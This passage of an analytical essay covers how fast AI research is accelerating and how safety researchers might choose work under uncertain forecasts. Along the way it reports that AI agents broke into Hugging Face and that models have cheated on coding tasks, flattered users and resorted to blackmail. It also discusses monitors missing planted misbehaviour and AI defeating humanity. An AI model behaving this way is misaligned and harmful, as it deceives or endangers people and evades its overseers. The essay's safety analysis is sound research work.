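3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

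Cotra's second step makes the condition for runaway progress stricter. If research work counts for only half of the combined input and computing power stops growing, each doubling of that input must bring more than two doublings of efficiency, rather than more than one. If an experiment takes a month to run, even a vast number of AI researchers cannot get the result in a week.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, names computing power as one limit on progress. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become another, because they will take up a growing share of researchers' time. On the other side, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,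 according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback described above.)

### Measuring how much AI helps

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers list 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

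METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they would not do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The early 2025 trial is therefore sound evidence about the tools of that time, but weak evidence about AI research in late 2026.

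OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report, uses data from the company's own researchers to estimate how often agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

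These results don't come from a controlled trial. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and in the September report OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

The rates are hard to turn into a speedup. If all tasks took people equally long and failed attempts saved no time, agents that finished 46% of tasks unaided would make researchers at most 1.85 times as productive. That is far below Cotra's tenfold guess for Anthropic. But an agent that needs one correction can still save hours, and agents do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

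### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of overall ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

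METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI's share matters more for takeoff than the doubling itself, because feedback from automated research could keep raising the pace of progress. Other changes, such as a new training method, can raise it once. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents were doing little research. This was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

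METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust the 80% figure. There is reasonably good public evidence that the pace has increased, at least on well-specified tasks, but little about the cause.

### How the forecasts moved

METR's estimate surprised people who follow this question closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In February, AI Futures Project judged that AI's help with research was behind the pace of *AI 2027*, but by November the group judged it to be ahead.

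Its members changed their forecasts accordingly. They use the term "superhuman AI researcher" for AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

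One report moved the forecasts substantially, even though its main evidence was secret. A safety plan based on the August forecast would have lost much of its expected preparation time within three months. The new date is no more certain than the old one, since METR would not be surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the historical rate.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps

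Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued for years about whether AI would advance smoothly. In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by ordinary standards, at about 19% growth a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because many companies compete to build useful AI. Before anyone had a system that could transform the world, somebody would probably have built a slightly worse one that was already having large effects.

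Yudkowsky expected a sharper break. He argued that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in size and detail, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and little happened until each splitting atom caused slightly more than one other to split. The reaction then grew by itself. The r in the feedback model above is similar, because a gradual change from just below 1 to just above it eventually makes an enormous difference.

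Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length in late 2021 and had trouble finding a disagreement that events would settle soon. They did disagree about whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence, and it bears more on the speed of AI progress in mathematics than on the shape of a takeoff.

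Since then, measures of AI ability have mostly risen without a single overwhelming jump, as Christiano expected. But AI began to speed up AI research before it had any large effect on economic output, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

Even recent jumps are hard to identify. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The record looks like steady acceleration once unreleased models are included, so outsiders may see a jump that the company did not.

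### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, considers it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop, leaving very little time to notice and fix problems. The plan also assumes that AI ability will not jump while computation and research effort grow smoothly, which it calls approximate continuity. This assumption doesn't limit how much ability can grow in a month, because both of those could themselves grow very fast.

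Continuity lets Google DeepMind test its methods on each new generation of models and correct mistakes as they appear. It also means safety measures need not work for arbitrarily powerful systems, so the plan covers abilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale and leaves more powerful ones for later. According to the plan, if a chatbot's immediate successor could replace all human labour, developers would almost certainly have missed some major problem.

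How much continuity helps still depends on speed. Suppose a safety team always prepares three doublings of software efficiency ahead. In the earlier example of ten doublings, with r at 2, the first three take nearly eight months and the last three take about three weeks. With r at 0.75, the first three take over 13 months and the last three more than five and a half years. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, but only in the slower one could people do most of the testing themselves.

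### What slow and fast takeoffs demand

In a slow takeoff, developers can learn from failures that are serious but not catastrophic. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. The pause took up a small part of the development cycle, but in the last stage of the fast example, efficiency would double about twice in two weeks.

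A slow takeoff also gives developers time to use one generation of AI to align the next. They would check a model carefully, have it help test and train a slightly more capable one, and then repeat. This works only if the helping model is honest and safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can work on alignment too, but warns that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities.

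Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its acceleration benefits safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

In a fast takeoff, developers would have to rely mainly on what they had prepared beforehand. They would need working monitors, secure computers, tests that run in days, people with the authority to stop training, and rules agreed in advance about when to use it. AI could do much of the remaining safety work, but only if developers already had good reason to trust it. Google DeepMind therefore favours measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods over theories that might give stronger guarantees but arrive too late.

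Rules about when to stop work only if the measurements they depend on arrive in time. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after that date. The review's main estimate also needed about a year of new scores, by which time a one-year takeoff would be over.

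Quicker measures are less reliable. A company can survey its staff within days, but METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's survey about AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Models can also be tested, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

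A plan to slow down at the critical moment must also cover more than one model. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where staff could run it. Over the next week, researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but they moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.

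## How to choose safety work when the path is uncertain

Safety researchers may need more than a year to develop a method, but forecasts of AI progress can change substantially within three months, as Kokotajlo's did in 2026. Researchers therefore have to choose projects while the forecasts are still changing.

People disagree about how to choose safety work. Some think the outcome is predictable whatever the path. Others write detailed scenarios, strengthen society's defences, try to push AI towards a safer design, or spread their work over several paths.

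### Predicting only the endpoint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take the first view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting which numbers a lottery will draw is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket will lose is an easy one. Similarly, we know an ice cube will melt in hot water even though nobody can follow each molecule. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their summary of such cases: "we know where almost all paths lead."

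Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive but easy to predict that it would cause human extinction. In their view, companies train AI systems without understanding what the systems learn, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody intended and would be able to defeat humanity. They don't expect gradual learning to solve this, because engineers can test and correct an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and after that their methods must work the first time. They want an international treaty to stop research toward superintelligence, whichever company is ahead.

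Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee LLMs, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and that the two later said their theory had always allowed for both.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models, which have cheated on coding tasks, flattered users excessively and resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the examples suggest human motives rather than alien ones. But if such behaviour can count against the theory, the theory is testable. However, both sides can explain the same behaviour, even the break-in at Hugging Face, since human hackers break into companies too. A fair test would require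 each side to write down its predictions beforehand, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did for the Mathematical Olympiad.

The lottery is also an unusually favourable comparison. If players pick six numbers out of 49, only one of about 14 million combinations wins. Nobody has a similar list of the ways AI could develop, so nobody can count how many end in disaster. According to Quirk, the book itself mentions an easy call that failed when Vesna Vulović survived a plane crash in 1972.

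The path also matters to their argument in other ways. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, expects visible harms to alarm the public before superintelligence arrives, which could lead to new rules. He also thinks each generation of AI could help align the next. In a story in their book, companies start using an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, although its developer has done no real safety testing. When Claude helped prove that hypothesis in November 2026, Anthropic was already publishing risk reports and had let METR examine its internal data.

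Their central claim also applies only to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Their treaty would monitor most high-performance AI chips, and that monitoring would be less effective if developers needed fewer chips for a leading model.

A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, doubts that it is certain to, and thinks that even a 10% chance is reason enough not to build one. A forecaster can accept this without knowing where almost all paths lead. But a researcher who accepts it still has to decide what to work on if governments do not stop the companies from building one.

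### Writing detailed scenarios

A detailed scenario can help with that decision. *AI 2027* is the best-known example. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky proposed a related method called "nearcasting", in which a planner asks what people should do if someone developed transformative AI in a world much like today's. The planner can then reason about real companies and training methods, and repeat the exercise as they change.

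Writing a scenario can expose gaps in a plan. For example, a company might promise to pause if its monitors find something dangerous. Anyone writing a believable scenario about that pause has to decide who reads the warnings at night and who can overrule the chief executive, details the plan may have left out.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using AI forecasts in this way. It points out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. It is enough that the war is plausible, would have serious consequences and would require preparation.

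The usual objection to detailed scenarios is that each added detail makes them less likely. If a scenario has ten details, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance of coming true, which is a good reason not to bet on all of it. But a plan that needs only two of the ten details may have a 64% chance of fitting what happens. Scenario writers could therefore make their work more useful by marking which details each recommendation depends on.

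A vivid scenario can also change events. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts affect funding and regulation, and that a narrative can reinforce itself. A story about an AI race between the United States and China could help persuade officials on both sides that they are already in one.

Scenarios also go out of date, as parts of *AI 2027* had by mid-2026. A planner who uses one should probably expect to rewrite it at least once a year.

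### Building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to rely less on forecasts of AI itself. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and consider resilience the most neglected.

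In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their proposals include using AI to look for weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A hospital that fixes these weaknesses is safer from both criminals and AI agents, no matter which company made the model.

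They contrast this with keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them, an approach they call brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls.

Their case for resilience depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It does not require AI to spread slowly, since an attacker can use a new model at once. As an example, they cite automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them better because they had fuller access to their own systems. Defense went less smoothly on the early internet, where for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

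Governments and companies spend little on resilience despite its usefulness. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, blames the way costs and benefits are distributed. Suppose a defence costs a hospital $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, but only $500,000 of that harm would fall on the hospital. The hospital would lose $500,000 by buying the defence, even though society as a whole would gain $4 million. Mengesha proposes commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent bodies to coordinate the response when prevention fails.

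The strongest disagreement is about self-improving AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that today's calculations of its limits will be irrelevant. The group also thinks organisations will slow AI down very little where it matters most, because AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Screening DNA orders might stop a person with a chatbot from making a pathogen, but a superintelligence might find another way to make one.

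Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. But in the same month, Lifland and colleagues looked at faster research inside AI companies and reached a much more urgent view.

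Resilience therefore depends on the path too, mainly on speed. Defences that take five years to build help little if the danger comes in two. Which defences are needed also depends on where people use AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks, so the list of systems that need protection will keep changing. Even so, most of these defences would be useful against ordinary criminals if the forecasts about AI proved wrong, while we can't say the same of most alignment research.

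### Steering towards an easier path

A researcher can also try to influence which path AI development takes. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that people who think LLMs are easier to align than other designs can do this by making LLMs more capable, which would raise the chance that the first superintelligence is an LLM.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first superintelligence has a 70% chance of being an LLM, and that the risk of disaster is 20% if it is and 60% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 32%. The table shows what happens if a researcher can change any one of these numbers by a tenth.

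| Work | Effect | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.0% |
| Make LLMs safer | Risk from an LLM falls from 20% to 18% | 30.6% |
| Make other designs safer, as Byrnes hopes to | Risk from another design falls from 60% to 54% | 30.2% |
| Make LLMs more capable | Chance that an LLM comes first rises from 70% to 77% | 29.2% |

Work on capabilities comes out best with these numbers, but the post acknowledges that the equal changes of a tenth are arbitrary. Companies already spend enormous sums on making LLMs more capable, so one more researcher may hardly affect which design wins.

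A bigger problem is that better LLMs could bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time for safety work. If the lost time raised both risks by a tenth, to 22% and 66%, the overall risk would be 32.1%, slightly worse than doing nothing. Ngo's account of how training on human judgements helped make ChatGPT popular suggests that this danger is real even when the people doing the work are trying to make AI safer.

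The benefit also depends on LLMs being much safer than the alternative:

reduction in risk = increase in the chance of the safer path × difference in risk between the paths

Here that is 7% × 40%, or 2.8 percentage points. It would be zero if the two designs were equally dangerous. The usual reason to trust LLMs more is that they learned from human writing, but this reason may be getting weaker because companies now add so much reinforcement learning.

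Developers can sometimes steer AI development without speeding it up. For example, they could agree to keep their models' reasoning readable even if latent reasoning worked slightly better. This would make AI less capable for a time, so it avoids the main danger of the LLM argument, but it would require rivals to keep to the agreement.

### Spreading work across paths

People who don't expect to change the path can hedge. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. An analyst tests a strategy in many simulated futures, finds the conditions where it does badly, revises it and tests it again. The aim is a strategy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best choice in few of them.

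Analysts often compare strategies by their regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available one. A small example shows how this can change the choice. Suppose the likelier of two paths has a 70% chance, and work for one path keeps 30% of its value if the other comes true. In the terms used earlier, the transfer is 0.3. The expected value of work on the likelier path is:

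0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 of its full value

Path-general work, which keeps most of its value across several paths, has to be worth more than 0.79 to beat this. A value of 0.75 on each path would fall short.

| Work | Value if the likelier path comes true | Value if the other path comes true | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the likelier path | 1 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.7 |
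| Specific to the other path | 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| Path-general | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Someone who trusts the 70% figure should choose work on the likelier path, but its advantage in expected value is small and reverses if that path's true probability is below about 64%. Few forecasters could tell a 64% chance from a 70% chance, which is a strong argument for path-general work in this case. Path-general work is also the better choice for someone who wants to avoid a bad mistake.

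Higher transfer makes path-specific work more attractive. With a transfer of 0.6, its expected value would be 0.88. A researcher who can easily adapt a method to a new design therefore has less need to look for one that works on every design.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments. They recommend investing in international forums, technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and ways to track trends, since these would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a new paradigm. Whether a plan counts as robust depends on which futures the analyst considers, and they admit that many of these preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts.

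### Dividing a budget

A funder can split its budget among several kinds of work. Early money on a problem often does more good than later money, because researchers start with the most promising ideas. A simple model of this makes the value of the work proportional to the square root of its budget, so four times the money gives twice the value.

If there are two paths and no transfer between them, the funder should choose the share x for the likelier path that maximises:

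0.7 × √x + 0.3 × √(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a little money from one path to the other makes no difference. This happens when the ratio of the two budgets equals the square of the ratio of the probabilities, (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4, so the more likely path should get about 84% of the money.

| Share for the likelier path | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 |
| 84% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

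Hedging raises expected value by about 9%, but an even split is barely better than not hedging. The best share to put on the likelier path is 69% if that path has a 60% chance, and 94% if it has an 80% chance.

The best split is more even when work on one path also helps on the other. If work keeps 30% of its value on the other path, each unit of work on the less likely path has an expected value of 0.51 instead of 0.30, while a unit on the more likely path rises only from 0.70 to 0.79. If transferred work adds to the work already done for a path, the more likely path's best share falls from 84% to 71%.

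These shares apply to the whole field, so the best choice for one funder or researcher depends on what others already do. Suppose other funders already spend $95 million on the likelier path and $5 million on the other. A new funder with $10 million should give all of it to the less likely path, even with no transfer, because that path would then have $15 million, still less than the $17 million it would get under the best split of the $110 million total. Someone who believes LLMs will probably remain dominant can therefore still have good reason to study brain-like AI.

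### When concentration works better

The square-root model assumes that returns diminish from the start. The opposite can happen if people get better at something by doing it. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, combined Wright's law with the theory that the economist Harry Markowitz developed for choosing investments. Their planner has to meet a fixed demand with some mix of two technologies, A and B. Each gets cheaper as the planner produces more of it, but random shocks also affect its cost. The planner tries to minimise:

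expected total cost + λ × variance of total cost

Here λ (lambda) measures how strongly the planner dislikes uncertainty. If λ is zero, the best plan is to produce only one technology, because splitting production would slow the learning in both. If λ is high, the best plan is to produce both, because they are unlikely to fall short of expectations at the same time.

In between, the best plan can change abruptly. Suppose A and B start at the same cost. Each doubling of production cuts the cost of A by 29%, while the cost of B falls faster but has slightly larger shocks. The planner should produce about 80% A if the figure for B is 38%, but about 80% B if it is 39%. No real planner could measure the rate of learning that precisely. An ordinary investor's best mix changes gradually as their estimates change, because buying a share does not make the company better at its work.

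Safety research may work similarly. A group that has studied probes for years has software, data and trained staff, so its next year of work may produce more than its first. If value grew with the square of the budget, putting everything into the likelier path would be worth 0.70, and the 84% split only 0.51. In practice, returns probably rise at first and diminish later, so a funder with a small budget should support one or two groups large enough to get through the slow early stage, and add more paths only as the budget grows.

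Way and colleagues also compare a cheap, mature technology with a young one that costs twice as much but learns faster. The young one is worth producing only if future demand is at least 20 times everything its makers have produced so far. By analogy, a new safety method is more worth starting if researchers have years to improve it. If powerful AI may be only a year away, existing methods look better.

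The model also supports concentrating on one technology when the same shocks affect both, because producing both then gives less protection. For example, two safety methods that rely on readable reasoning would both fail if companies moved to latent reasoning, so funding both would be a poor hedge.

This is an analogy, since Way and colleagues modelled production costs, not research. They also assumed that experience with one technology does not help with the other. Their planner fixes the whole plan at the start, while a real planner can revise it in response to what happens.

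### Tripwires

A planner who intends to change course can set tripwires, which are observations chosen in advance that trigger a change of plan. Choosing them in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. The three tripwires below and their thresholds are illustrative.

| | Current plan | Tripwire | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Monitor models by reading their written reasoning | Monitors miss more than a fifth of deliberately planted misbehaviour in two leading models in a row | Move most staff to probes and tests of behaviour |
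| Leadership | Develop safety methods with one company | A rival leads an agreed index of ability for six months | Publish the methods and adapt them to the rival's models |
| Speed | Start research projects that take two years | AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, in an independent test | Start only projects that can finish within six months |

Kraus mentions an AI that begins to think in a language its developers cannot interpret as a warning sign. This could also serve as a design tripwire. The leadership tripwire needs a long period because the leader can change within weeks, and a research team that moved each time would get little done.

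The speed tripwire comes from Sarma and colleagues, who also suggest reassessing plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That threshold would be hard to apply because the success rates of OpenAI's agents vary so much between research tasks that whether it has been met depends on which tasks one counts.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making any response automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. One compromise is to require the team to meet within two weeks of the triggering observation and carry out the planned change unless it gives written reasons not to.

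A tripwire is useful only if it leaves enough time:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to build the replacement

Suppose a new design appears 12 months before it becomes dangerous. If researchers need three months to notice that their monitors no longer work, one month to decide and ten to develop new monitors, they finish two months too late. If a small group's earlier work on the design cuts the ten months to five, they finish three months early. Work on an unlikely path is therefore worth more than the budget model implies, because it also makes switching faster.

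Some preparations take so long that they need to begin before a tripwire is reached. Sarma and colleagues give the example of unemployment insurance and retraining. A government can wait for job losses before it spends the money, but it needs years to pass the laws and set up the programmes. They also argue that security measures should take effect when a dangerous ability first exists, not when a company puts it on sale.

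Speed is the hardest case, because faster progress leaves less time to respond to warnings. In the earlier example of a 12-month takeoff, a team that needs nine months to notice, decide and build would have to act before software efficiency had finished its first doubling. Acting that early, it would sometimes respond to a false alarm and lose months of useful research. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers will get only one attempt, waiting for clearer evidence would be much more dangerous.
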